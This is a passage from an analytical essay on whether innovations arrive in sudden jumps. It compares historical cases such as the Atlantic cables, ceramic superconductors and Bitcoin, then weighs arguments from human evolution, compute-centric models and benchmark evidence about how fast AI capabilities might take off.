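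The timing depended heavily on Cyrus Field, who led the attempts, put in his own money, and formed new companies when investors lost interest. Grace thinks he may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years, but he could hardly have changed the size of the jump, because whoever laid the first good cable would have beaten ships by about as much. The second cable, laid in 1866 by the *Great Eastern*, was about twice as heavy as the first. The ship's huge size helped, but the first cable had crossed the ocean without that ship.

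### The superconductors of 1986 and 1987

The ceramic superconductors come closest of all the cases here to a large gain from modest work. Researchers gained 60 kelvins between 1986 and 1987, which would have taken about 150 years at the old pace of 0.41 kelvins a year. The first group was two physicists at an IBM laboratory near Zurich, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, and the groups that followed were also small. None of them needed plants on the scale of the Manhattan Project's.

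The record-breaking step was simple to describe. The 1986 ceramic contained lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. The one that superconducted above 90 kelvins had yttrium in place of lanthanum and different proportions of the other elements. A chemist who knew the first compound had an obvious list of substitutes to try.

The small teams depended on that list, which had taken 75 years to get. They also relied on other physicists' methods for cooling materials and detecting when their resistance vanished. But for someone trying to predict the record in January 1987, only the easy work that remained was relevant.

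Grace wonders why researchers found the least surprising of the new materials first. A family of materials probably has many mediocre members and few excellent ones, so a search would usually find a mediocre one first. Grace guesses that fame also plays a part, because a mediocre material becomes famous only if somebody finds it before the better ones. If either explanation is right, a discovery that barely beats the record deserves more attention if it comes from a new family than from an old one. The first ceramic was barely above the trend, but it was the best warning anyone had of the jump a year later.

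The new temperature was above 77 kelvins, the point below which nitrogen is liquid, so the materials could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. Practical uses came more slowly than many people expected in 1987, because the materials were brittle ceramics that engineers found very difficult to turn into long wires that carry large currents. Manufacturers eventually learned to make them into flexible tapes, which are now valuable in very strong magnets, but most hospital scanners still use the older metal wires, cooled with helium. The temperature record rose within a year, but the practical gain has taken decades because wires need several properties at once and the discovery improved only one of them.

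### Famous inventions without a clear jump

Penicillin, the cotton gin and the printing press changed the world by most accounts, but none produced a clear jump in the metrics that AI Impacts checked. There are three different reasons for this.

#### Penicillin

Penicillin was hard to develop. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect in 1928, but doctors didn't have enough of the drug for ordinary patients until the mid-1940s, after governments and drug companies made its production a wartime priority.

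The drug's effect on syphilis is hard to see in the figures. Deaths in the United States became much rarer around the time it arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using it widely. Neither deaths nor cases were ever more than ten years ahead of their trend. Earlier drugs and public health work must have caused much of the decline.

Syphilis may be a poor test case for penicillin. Grace's group chose it because it was a key use of the drug, but it already had a fairly effective treatment. A patient with an infected wound in 1935 had much worse options. Even for wounds, the sulfa drugs of the late 1930s came first and produced some of the improvement that people now credit to penicillin. The evidence supports the claim that penicillin was not a jump in treating syphilis, but it does little to show whether penicillin was one in treating bacterial infections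 in general.

#### The cotton gin

The cotton gin was easy to invent by comparison. Eli Whitney built a working machine in 1793, within months of hearing about the problem. AI Impacts' best guess is that his gin was a moderate jump in how much cotton one person could clean in a day, but the data are poor and two obscure earlier gins look like bigger jumps.

The wider effect of Whitney's gin is just as unclear. American cotton production was growing extremely fast before the gin and kept growing at about the same rate afterwards. People also kept using other methods for at least sixty years, which suggests the gin was not overwhelmingly better for every kind of cotton.

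The gin may have mattered even though cotton production grew steadily. Planters may have been running out of land suited to the kinds of cotton that older gins could handle, in which case growth would have slowed without a new machine. Production totals alone can't show how much the gin mattered, because a historian would also need to know what planters could have grown without it.

#### The printing press

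The data on the printing press are too coarse to show clearly whether it caused an unusual jump. Grace's group looked at the number of manuscripts and books produced in each century and found a jump after the press, but neighbouring centuries have jumps nearly as large. The series also has only one point per century, so a new record a hundred years ahead of the trend is only one data point early. The press more clearly marks the start of faster growth that continued for centuries.

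Johannes Gutenberg's work on printing took a lot of money and effort for one craftsman, but very little for a society. He had to develop a way to cast large numbers of identical letters from a mould, and a metal alloy that suited it. He borrowed 1,600 guilders from Johann Fust, who sued him in 1455 to recover the money. Very little other effort was going into the problem. By a rough estimate, Europe was then producing perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year, which took 25,000 person-years of labour. Nearly all of that labour went into copying books rather than looking for a better way to make them.

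Gutenberg also benefited from cheap paper, which water-powered mills had made available since the 13th century. A press would have been much less useful to printers who had to buy parchment. Crediting the press with all the growth in books would repeat the mistake of crediting a machine's output to its last part. Still, printing looks like a case in which a small effort unlocked a great deal. The records show no clear jump, but that is weak evidence against this view, because records with one point per century could hardly have shown one.

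### Easy ideas that came late

If people find easy and valuable ideas quickly, few such ideas should have sat unused for decades. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he thinks it has happened. His examples include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, an unusually shaped baseball bat from 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

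#### The wheeled suitcase

The suitcase is the more familiar example. Bernard Sadow, an American luggage executive, patented a suitcase on wheels in 1972. It lay flat and the traveller pulled it by a strap. Robert Plath, an airline pilot, invented the upright version with a long handle in 1987. Wheels are thousands of years old, so neither man had to wait for a technical advance.

It is less clear that nobody had thought of a wheeled suitcase. The journalist Katrine Marçal, in *Mother of Invention* (2021), points to wheeled luggage devices on sale in Britain decades before Sadow's patent. On her account, the obstacle was social, because men thought they ought to carry their bags and the trade did not expect many women to travel alone. Others emphasise porters, who carried bags for travellers who could afford it, and the growth of airports with long, smooth floors. These explanations all accept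 that a wheeled suitcase was feasible much earlier, but they attribute the delay to a lack of demand, while Byrnes attributes it to nobody having had the idea.

The wheels also didn't unlock very much. They made travel more comfortable for many people, but anyone who needed to move a heavy bag in 1960 could already use a trolley. The suitcase shows that an easy improvement can go unused for decades in a competitive industry, but not that a very large improvement can.

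#### Bitcoin

Bitcoin is a better example for Byrnes's purpose. It is a digital currency in which computers around the world, rather than a bank, keep a shared record of who owns what. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described it in a short 2008 paper and started the network in January 2009, after about a year and a half of programming by Nakamoto's own account. Even if Nakamoto was a small team, this was very little work compared with what banks and software companies were putting into payments.

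Most of Bitcoin's parts were old. The paper builds on a 1991 method for proving when a digital document existed, and on a 1997 scheme that made senders of junk email spend computing time on calculations. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, outlined a similar currency in 1998. With these parts, somebody could probably have built a version of Bitcoin around 2000, though slower connections and smaller disks would have made it harder to run. That implies a delay of about ten years, much shorter than the delay for the suitcase.

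The idea behind Bitcoin was hard to find, though it can be described briefly. Other cryptographers had tried to create digital money but had not seen how to stop people from spending the same coin twice without relying on a central authority. Once Nakamoto published the program, it was trivial to copy, and rival currencies based on the same code appeared within about two years.

The size of the gain depends on one's view of Bitcoin. The network had no earlier metric to beat. Its coins were worth almost nothing at first, which fits Korzekwa's pattern of poor first versions, but they later became very valuable. A high price shows that people want to hold the coins, but it is weaker evidence that the coins let people do something important that they could not do before.

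Byrnes supports the general point with examples from mathematics and statistics. There is a million-dollar prize, and lasting fame, for proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but nobody had won it when he wrote. The proof might be long and intricate, or it might look simple in hindsight. He also thinks the study of cause and effect in statistics was confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework.

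These examples are good evidence that a simple idea can stay hidden from clever, motivated people. They are weaker evidence for sudden gains in capability, because a proof or a framework usually needs more work before it changes what anyone can do. The first ceramic superconductor is perhaps a stronger example than any on Byrnes's list, because physicists had missed its simple recipe for decades and a large gain followed soon after its discovery.

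### Macroinventions and continuity

In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that some inventions come in leaps. He separates macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without a clear precedent, from microinventions, which are small improvements to existing techniques. He thinks microinventions are far more common and account for most gains in productivity, but that they would eventually run into diminishing returns if occasional macroinventions did not give people new techniques to improve.

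George Basalla argues in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) that every new artefact descends from earlier ones. He says inventions look like leaps because people forget or conceal what came before, like stories about heroic inventors, and mistake a large effect on society for a large change in the technology. For example, he traces Whitney's cotton gin back to the charka, an Indian machine that squeezed seeds out of cotton between two rollers.

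Basalla and Mokyr disagree less about jumps than it first appears, because both are mainly concerned with the novelty of an idea, which differs from the difficulty of a step and the capability it unlocks. The *Great Eastern* combined paddles, a propeller and sails, all already in use, so Basalla could easily trace its ancestors, yet it was centuries ahead in size. The first Atlantic cable was a land telegraph made waterproof and very long. By contrast, the hot-air balloon of 1783 fits Mokyr's definition as well as any invention could, but it had little economic use for a long time.

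Superconductors show the division even more clearly. The best candidate for a macroinvention is the ceramic of 1986, which came from a kind of material that few people had considered but raised the record temperature only modestly. The clear jump in temperature came a year later from a change of ingredients, which Mokyr would presumably call a microinvention. A routine improvement on a radical idea can therefore produce a larger jump than the idea itself did.

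Basalla's claim is also hard to refute, because a historian who looks widely enough can find an ancestor for almost any machine, just as almost any innovation looks smooth on some metric. His work is more useful as a warning about famous cases. It matches Grace's finding that much of the cotton gin's apparent jump disappears once its forgotten predecessors are counted. But people can use an ancestor to foresee what is coming only if they can tell which of many obscure machines will matter, and an observer in 1985 could not have picked out copper oxides from everything else physicists were testing.

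### The cases together

The ratings in this table are a rough assessment made here from the evidence above, and other people could reasonably change several of them.

| Case | Difficulty | Jump on a metric | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* | Large | Large, in size | Little as a liner, considerable as a cable ship |
| Paris Gun | Probably large | Large in altitude, but overstated | Little |
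| Atlantic cables | Large | Large, for short messages | Brief in 1858, large from 1866 |
| Superconductors, 1986–87 | Small for the last step, large for the whole search | Large, in temperature | Slow and specialised |
| Penicillin for syphilis | Large | None clear | Large |
| Cotton gin | Small | Uncertain | Large, though other gins stayed in use |
| Printing press | Small for a society, large for Gutenberg | None clear, but faster growth | Very large |
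| Wheeled suitcase | Small | None measured | Wide but modest |
| Bitcoin | Small to build, hard to conceive | No earlier metric | Disputed |

The last two columns are only loosely related. Penicillin and the printing press were enormously useful, but researchers found no clear jump in the records they examined. The *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun and the superconductors were large jumps but had little use at first. Only the cables and, for the military, the atomic bomb combined a clear jump with great practical value soon afterwards. Both took years of expensive work.

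No case in the table combined a plainly easy step with a clear jump and immediate, great usefulness. The superconductors were not very useful at once, and finding them was not easy if the earlier search counts. The printing press may come closest, since better records of what each printer could produce might well show a jump.

Nine cases cannot show that such innovations are rare. If one innovation in ten combined all three properties, a random sample of nine would still include none about 39 percent of the time. If three in ten did, that would happen about 4 percent of the time, so a random sample of this size could rule out only a high rate. This sample is also far from random, since the *Great Eastern* was chosen because it was a spectacular failure and the suitcase as an example of an idea that came late.

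The surviving records also bias the ratings by making small projects look easier than they were. A bankrupt shipyard leaves accounts and court cases, but small failed experiments often leave nothing. The table is most useful for single counterexamples, which hold however the cases were chosen. The *Great Eastern* shows that a huge effort can set a record with little immediate use, and the ceramic of 1987 shows that a small team can get more than a century ahead of a 75-year trend when someone else has just found the right kind of material.

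## The argument from human evolution to artificial intelligence

Human evolution is the most famous example of an easy step with an enormous gain. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor around six million years ago, which is only about 1 percent of the time since the first animals with brains appeared. Since then humans, unlike chimpanzees, have built cities, power stations and spacecraft. If a small change to an ape's brain could unlock so much, perhaps a small change to an AI system could too.

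Written out, the argument has four parts:

1. Little evolutionary time separates humans from chimpanzees, so their brains must be similar in design.
2. Only humans have built science and industry.
3. A small change in the design of a brain therefore unlocked a huge capability.
4. AI systems are also designs for producing intelligence, so a small change to one of them could unlock a huge capability.

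Few people dispute that humans can build spacecraft and other apes can't. Critics of the argument claim either that culture produced most of this difference in ability, or that the way evolution produced humans is weak evidence of how engineers will develop artificial intelligence.

### What natural selection got for its effort

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the most detailed defence of the argument. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He suggested that a machine smarter than any human could design an even smarter one, which could then do the same. How far this would go depends on how quickly further improvements get harder.

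Suppose an AI system starts with one unit of ability and each year does as many units of research on itself as it has units of ability. If each further unit of ability takes one unit of research, the system doubles its ability every year and has 1,024 units after ten years. If the next unit always takes as much research as the system's current ability, it gains one unit a year and has 11 units after ten years. If ability rises only with the logarithm of research, self-improvement stops almost at once. With a base-10 logarithm, 1,000 units of research add 3 units of ability, and using those 3 units to do more research raises the gain to only 3.0013.

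Yudkowsky argues from the fossil record that the difficulty of improving the brain rose slowly. If each improvement had been far harder than the last, evolution should have slowed down. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus*, an early human, to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape, to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison heavily oversimplified, but reaches roughly the same conclusion after a longer analysis.

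Brain size provides some support. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy it used, better brain design would have let early humans do the same thinking with smaller brains, but their brains grew. Yudkowsky admits that this is weak evidence of how large the returns were. It mainly counts against the idea that each gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

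He also uses a result from genetics. If a new mutation gives its bearers a share *s* more offspring, in a population of *N*:

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2*s*

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

In a population of 500,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent has a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations, or 22,000 years. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.03 percent has a 0.06 percent chance and would take over two million years. Many mutations can spread at once, but if the benefit of each had become tiny, human intelligence could hardly have evolved in the time available.

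The formula measures offspring, though, not intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if everyone wanted to mate with whoever seemed smartest, being slightly smarter could have led to many more children. An AI system working on a scientific problem would get no similar reward for being slightly better.

Natural selection for intelligence may also have become much stronger over time, so that the last few million years contained far more selection than their length suggests. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says the gap between chimpanzees and humans could then have come from a lot of selection with ordinary returns. This makes humans a weaker example of a small step. His 2013 evidence better supports the claim that brains stayed improvable than the claim that one small change transformed them.

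The fossil record also stops at humans, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to go beyond them. Yudkowsky sees no reason why difficulty should rise sharply just above our level, and points out that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This limitation is good evidence that better minds are possible, but weaker evidence about how much work they would take. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else.

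### Luck, and the difference between evolution and engineers

Evolution's success in producing human intelligence could be misleading evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone able to consider the question will be on a planet where it did. Humans might then be the result of an extremely hard step that happened to succeed here.

Yudkowsky answers with an example about lockpickers. Each has five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes ten hours or more on average. A few lucky lockpickers open all five. For them, a lock that usually takes a hundred hours takes no longer, on average, than one that usually takes ten, and the five successes fall roughly at random across the five hours. By the same reasoning, the hard steps on a lucky planet should be spread across its whole history. If Earth had five such steps in 4.5 billion years,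 the chance that a particular one took under six million years is about 0.7 percent. The step from ape to human was therefore probably not one of them, and luck is a poor explanation for its speed.

A step that was easy for evolution could still be hard for engineers, but Yudkowsky thinks it is more common for a step to be hard for evolution and easy for engineers. Animals almost never evolve freely turning wheels, because half a wheel is useless, while an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building it. Yudkowsky would also be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach the human level, because the two species' brains share most of their parts and evolution needed far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to humans.

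But engineers may never build anything like a *Homo erectus*. Chess programs beat the best humans while lacking most of what a mouse can do, so AI does not have to gain abilities in the order animals did. Yudkowsky says that if the 80-and-90-year story happened, he would conclude that researchers had found another route to the earlier abilities.

### Evolution was not selecting for technology

Paul Christiano gave the most influential reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing tools or doing science, so natural selection was not making apes better at these tasks. It would therefore be unsurprising if a few simple changes could make a chimpanzee much better at them. Knowledge also helps a whole group, while selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation.

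On this account, technology was a by-product of selection for other things, much as the Paris Gun's altitude record was a by-product of its range, and by-products can jump. Christiano expects AI to improve more smoothly because developers want useful systems and constantly test for usefulness. AI Impacts similarly argues that it is unclear whether humans improved on earlier hominids at surviving and having children by more than those hominids had improved on other animals. If somebody had bred apes for technology, the group would have expected them to produce animals like humans but somewhat worse, perhaps with chimpanzee-sized brains.

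Yudkowsky responded to the essay in a commentary published in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that progress may look different when people aim for general intelligence, but he thinks we can still learn from the fact that evolution produced it by accident. Selection for chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans produced a brain that could later design a nuclear power station. He argues that natural selection adds only a modest number of genes at a time, so some fairly small change to an ape must make it competent in a huge range of new subjects at once. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology that humans have, but less than 10 percent of the impact.

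He also accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance, by reasoning that evolution was different, so the human case does not apply and progress will be smooth by default. The accusation is partly fair, because Christiano's reply removes a reason to expect a jump without showing what the path to advanced AI looks like. His case for smoothness has to rest on other technologies, where large robust jumps have been rare.

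Yudkowsky's argument about what is possible is stronger than Christiano's if the brain, not culture, accounts for the difference. Christiano's view of what to expect is still more convincing, because we can know that a general design exists without knowing how many useful but worse designs engineers will build first. Yudkowsky himself described GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as having a broad but shallow generality that no animal has, and said that such systems were somewhat more likely to follow a gradual path.

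### How much of the gain came from culture

AI Impacts doubts that humans owe their success mainly to greater individual intelligence, because language lets them share what they know. A human raised alone could not build a spacecraft. *Chimpanzee material culture* describes the gap between the technology chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers use to get food as "surprisingly narrow". Chimpanzee communities have different sets of tools, and their surroundings do not fully explain the differences.

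Modern humans have existed for around 300,000 years, and for nearly all that time they had no science or industry. By about 10,000 years ago they had spread to almost every land habitat outside Antarctica. *The cultural evolution of technology* describes spears, clothing, fire-making tools and boats as crucial to this spread. No individual had to invent all of them, because each generation inherited the techniques of the one before.

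Small differences in learning can have large effects on culture. If people correctly pass on a skill with probability *p* each time, the skill lasts on average for 1 / (1 − *p*) attempts:

| Chance of copying correctly | Average number of attempts before the skill is lost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

If a group invents one skill per generation and each generation learns 90 percent of the previous generation's skills, the group would level off at about 10 skills. At 99 percent, it would level off at about 100. The real gain would be larger because people combine old skills into new ones. Slightly better learning could therefore make a society far more capable without making each person far more capable alone.

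The culture reply weakens the argument about AI mainly because AI developers already have the gain that culture brought humans. AI systems learn from a vast store of human writing. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, develops this point in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, where "sharp left turn" means a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died, so a way to pass learning on brought an enormous improvement. AI developers already keep what a system learns in training and can copy it as often as they like, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump in AI.

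Yudkowsky anticipated much of this and argues both sides. Humans may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold of sharing knowledge, since people cannot transfer a skill directly from one mind to another. A thousand linked copies of Einstein might work together far better than a thousand physicists do. But going from no sharing to 1 percent may bring much more than going from 1 percent to 99. However, the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech, which is odd if first crossing the threshold mattered most.

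He also thinks that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could pass on skills perfectly and had a million years. If so, it is a mistake to divide the credit between brains and culture, because a scientific society needs both. The brain may seem responsible for the whole gain for the same reason that the last part added to a machine seems responsible for everything the machine can do.

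### Whether researchers would overlook a simple change

Christiano's reply assumes that people trying to make AI useful will find the easy improvements as they go. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questions this in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gives a 50 percent chance that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that researchers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. If Christiano needs both to be true and the two are independent, his reply has a 15 percent chance of holding. Yet Ngo says he moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress, because these questions are hard to define and leave out most of what matters.

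Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He assigns a 40 percent probability to the possibility that culture is not very useful until a species has good memory, abstraction and social skills. In that case, the usefulness of culture rises abruptly, and AI might show a similar rise. He assigns 45 percent to Christiano's explanation, that culture would be useful but individual selection does not favour it. For example, a speaker gains nothing without a listener, and a listener has to worry about lies. He assigns the remaining 15 percent to the possibility that culture is too complex for animals without those other skills.

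Ngo points out a difficulty with Christiano's explanation. Many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour, often starting among relatives, despite similar problems of trust. If early culture would have been even more useful than altruism, it is strange that it did not spread the same way. Ngo still finds it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

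Researchers have overlooked important ideas. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks, the approach behind most AI today. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could add to an ape's abilities.

How much it matters that researchers overlooked an idea could depend on computing power. An idea that replaces computing power is worth less once computers are cheap, while an idea that lets researchers make good use of more computing power is worth more the later they find it, because more is available by then. Ngo suspects that AI has moved from the first kind of idea towards the second, but is very uncertain. AI Impacts gives a reason for doubt, which is that if adding hardware brings unusually large gains, developers will already be using a great deal of it, unless another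 discovery has only just made it worthwhile.

Developers could also produce abilities by accident, as evolution did. They may train a system on whatever they can easily measure and hope that the skill carries over to other work. Unlike natural selection, which never kept apes for being good at science, developers will keep the systems that turn out to be useful, even if their methods are clumsy. But they can only test designs that somebody has built, and researchers can miss a good one for decades, as they did with ceramic superconductors.

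AI Impacts considers the hominid argument weak but says it could change its mind depending on whether individual humans are radically better than apes at something evolution could have been selecting for, how much of human success comes from individual ability, and how brain size relates to particular skills. Researchers could make progress on these questions about apes and people without waiting for advanced AI.

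### Thirty person-years to superintelligence

Steven Byrnes, who studies how people might build brain-like AI safely, published a more specific version of the argument in June 2025. He expects a new kind of AI to need between 0 and 30 person-years of further research to go from first looking impressive to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He reads *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published that April, as putting the same gap at millions of person-years, which is more than 30,000 times his highest figure.

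The estimate depends on several premises. Byrnes thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core and that large language models, which learn mostly by imitating human text, lack it. He cites the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as evidence that the core exists. The cortex consists of around 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one general learning method. Its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body. People have used this design, unmodified, to invent farming, computers and rockets.

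He does not expect the core to be easy to find, and guesses that the new method is 5 to 25 years away. But once it works at all, he expects it to need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card even for training. He expects the move from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take at most about two years, and possibly almost no time.

Byrnes thinks most of the work on a new AI method would come before it attracted much attention, because it would first have to do something language models cannot. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that took little more. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, his does not depend on AI improving itself.

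Byrnes's view and the one in *AI 2027* can lead to equally fast progress in calendar time. In *AI 2027*, an enormous amount of work remains, but vast numbers of AIs do the research quickly. Byrnes thinks hardly any work is left. Thirty person-years would take a team of 15 about two years. Someone watching research budgets might get some warning in the *AI 2027* scenario, but almost none in Byrnes's.

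#### Worse versions first

The cortex is decent evidence that a compact and powerful learning method exists, but not that a nearly finished version would be useless. Language models also have a fairly simple core, which somebody could probably explain in a short guide, but researchers needed years to get from the basic idea to good systems.

A less efficient version would probably also come first. If the final method needs one graphics card, a version a thousand times less efficient needs a thousand, and large AI companies have far more than that. They could then see impressive results while the method still needed much improvement. They might also get something useful sooner by combining an early version with language models, which would bring the method closer to existing trends.

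Evolution gives another reason to expect useful early versions. A new part of the brain could persist only if it helped, or at least did little harm, when it appeared. The human brain must therefore have evolved from a long series of working brains. But researchers who copy it need not follow the same order. Somebody copying a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, although inventors built many cruder engines first. One part of the brain could also provide most of the value.

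Byrnes accepts that his method will work badly before it works well. He thinks the bad versions will be worse than language models, so only a few specialists will care about them, and that the last 30 person-years will cover everything from the first impressive result onwards. He says a critic who expects slower progress has to name an obstacle that would hold back a system already doing impressive work, and that hundreds of person-years would not remove.

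The history of Go makes inefficiency a plausible candidate. One version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to better than the best in about 25 hours of training. But Go programs in general took many years to get through the human range, and some reached a respectable level by imitating human games. By one rough estimate, going far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power as reaching a skilled human level, if developers choose the best design for each level. A company with a large data centre might scale up that much quickly, but it would have to either build and train several worse systems along the way or deliberately skip them.

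The argument that early versions will use a lot of computing power seems stronger than Byrnes's case against it, because companies have both the computers and a reason to try. That argument fails if nobody realises that the method is worth running on a large computer, which could happen in a field as small as the one Byrnes describes.

### The difficulty gap

Forecasters can put the difficulty of a step directly into a model. Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, did this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). "Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from moderately to extremely capable. Davidson starts the clock when AI could readily do 20 percent of the mental work in the economy, weighted by its economic value in 2020, and stops it when AI could do all of it. Then:

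takeoff time = difficulty gap / speed of crossing it

He measured the gap in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A method that gets the same result from half the computing power doubles effective compute. His best guess was that the more capable system would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the less capable one, and his median takeoff time was around three years. Together these imply that effective compute would grow about 22-fold a year on average.

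The table shows how the answer changes with other gaps and speeds:

| Difficulty gap | Growth of 3.2-fold a year | Growth of 22-fold a year | Growth of 1,000-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 years | 9 months | 4 months |
| 100 times | 4 years | 18 months | 8 months |
| 10,000 times | 8 years | 3 years | 16 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 12 years | 4.5 years | 2 years |

The speed will not stay constant if AI helps with the research. If the first factor of ten takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all four take less than two years instead of four. Davidson's full model includes this effect, along with rising investment and better chips.

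The comparison with chimpanzees can go into the same formula. The human brain is four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Training a model four times larger on four times as much data would take 16 times as much computing power, which developers would reach in about 11 months at 22-fold growth a year. But Yudkowsky thinks the difference between the two brains comes mostly from better algorithms, not size, in which case 16 is too low. A chimpanzee also cannot do 20 percent of the mental work in a human economy, so the comparison does not match Davidson's starting point.

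Later work has changed the framework in several ways. In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth looked only at AI research itself and asked what would happen if the supply of computer chips stayed fixed. They concentrated on a number *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the simplest version, AI systems do all the research, and doubling their efficiency doubles the amount of work they do. The time each doubling takes then changes by a factor of:

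2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 1, the pace stays the same. If *r* is a half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Researchers can try to answer the earlier question about rising difficulty by measuring *r*, though estimates of it are very uncertain. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden concluded that such a feedback loop would probably produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, but was unlikely to produce more than ten.

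Other researchers have rebuilt different parts of the model. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published GATE, a model that also calculates how much investors would choose to spend as automation spreads. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, treats the automation of programming separately from that of research judgment, since AI may become good at one well before the other.

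These changes would not satisfy Byrnes. The models estimate the gap from how present methods improve with more computing power, but he expects a new method that improves along a completely different curve. If he is right, it is still correct to divide the difficulty gap by the speed of crossing it, but data on language models cannot be used to estimate the gap.

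## Whether AI systems have advanced in jumps

Most of the evidence on AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A benchmark score can jump while a system's ability rises steadily, or stay flat while its ability jumps. Scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how they depend on ability.

### How a test can create or hide a jump

A common model of test results assumes that the chance of success depends on a system's ability, *a*, minus the task difficulty, *d*:

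chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

Task difficulty is how hard a test item is for the system, which is separate from the difficulty of a step.

Suppose a system's ability rises by six units a year, and every task in a benchmark is equally hard:

| Months | Ability minus task difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 6 | −3 | 5% |
| 12 | 0 | 50% |
| 18 | 3 | 95% |
| 24 | 6 | 99.8% |

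The score rises by less than 5 points in the first six months and by 45 in the next six, although the system's ability grows by the same amount in both periods. The score goes from 5 to 95 percent in about a year without anything unusual happening to the system. If the tasks were spread evenly over 24 units of difficulty, the same system would need nearly four years to make that gain.

The same benchmark can fail to show a real jump. If the system made a year's progress in one day while it was 12 units below the tasks, its score would rise from almost zero to 0.2 percent, and probably nobody would notice.

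Tasks with many steps produce jumps in a similar way. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes 0.5 percent of these tasks, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 61 percent. For somebody who can only use finished tasks, that is a real jump in capability, even if the system's reliability on single steps rose gradually.

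### Emergent abilities

In the early 2020s, researchers argued about whether AI systems had advanced in jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which language models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

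Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring method caused most of the leaps. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92 percent of the apparent leaps occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the leap became a gradual rise. They also made image-recognition systems appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

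Later work partly supports each side. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than chance until their error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even when the score gives partial credit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that briefly training small models on the task itself makes the ability appear earlier, which gives researchers some warning. In the best cases, this let them predict when the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

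Scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. Even the real ones were jumps relative to model size, not relative to time or effort. A model ten times larger may suddenly be able to add numbers, but someone still had to pay to build the larger model.

### The Epoch index since 2024

Combining many benchmarks is one way around the limits of a single one. Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index from nearly 40 benchmarks by fitting a version of the logistic curve to all the results together. This puts every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale.

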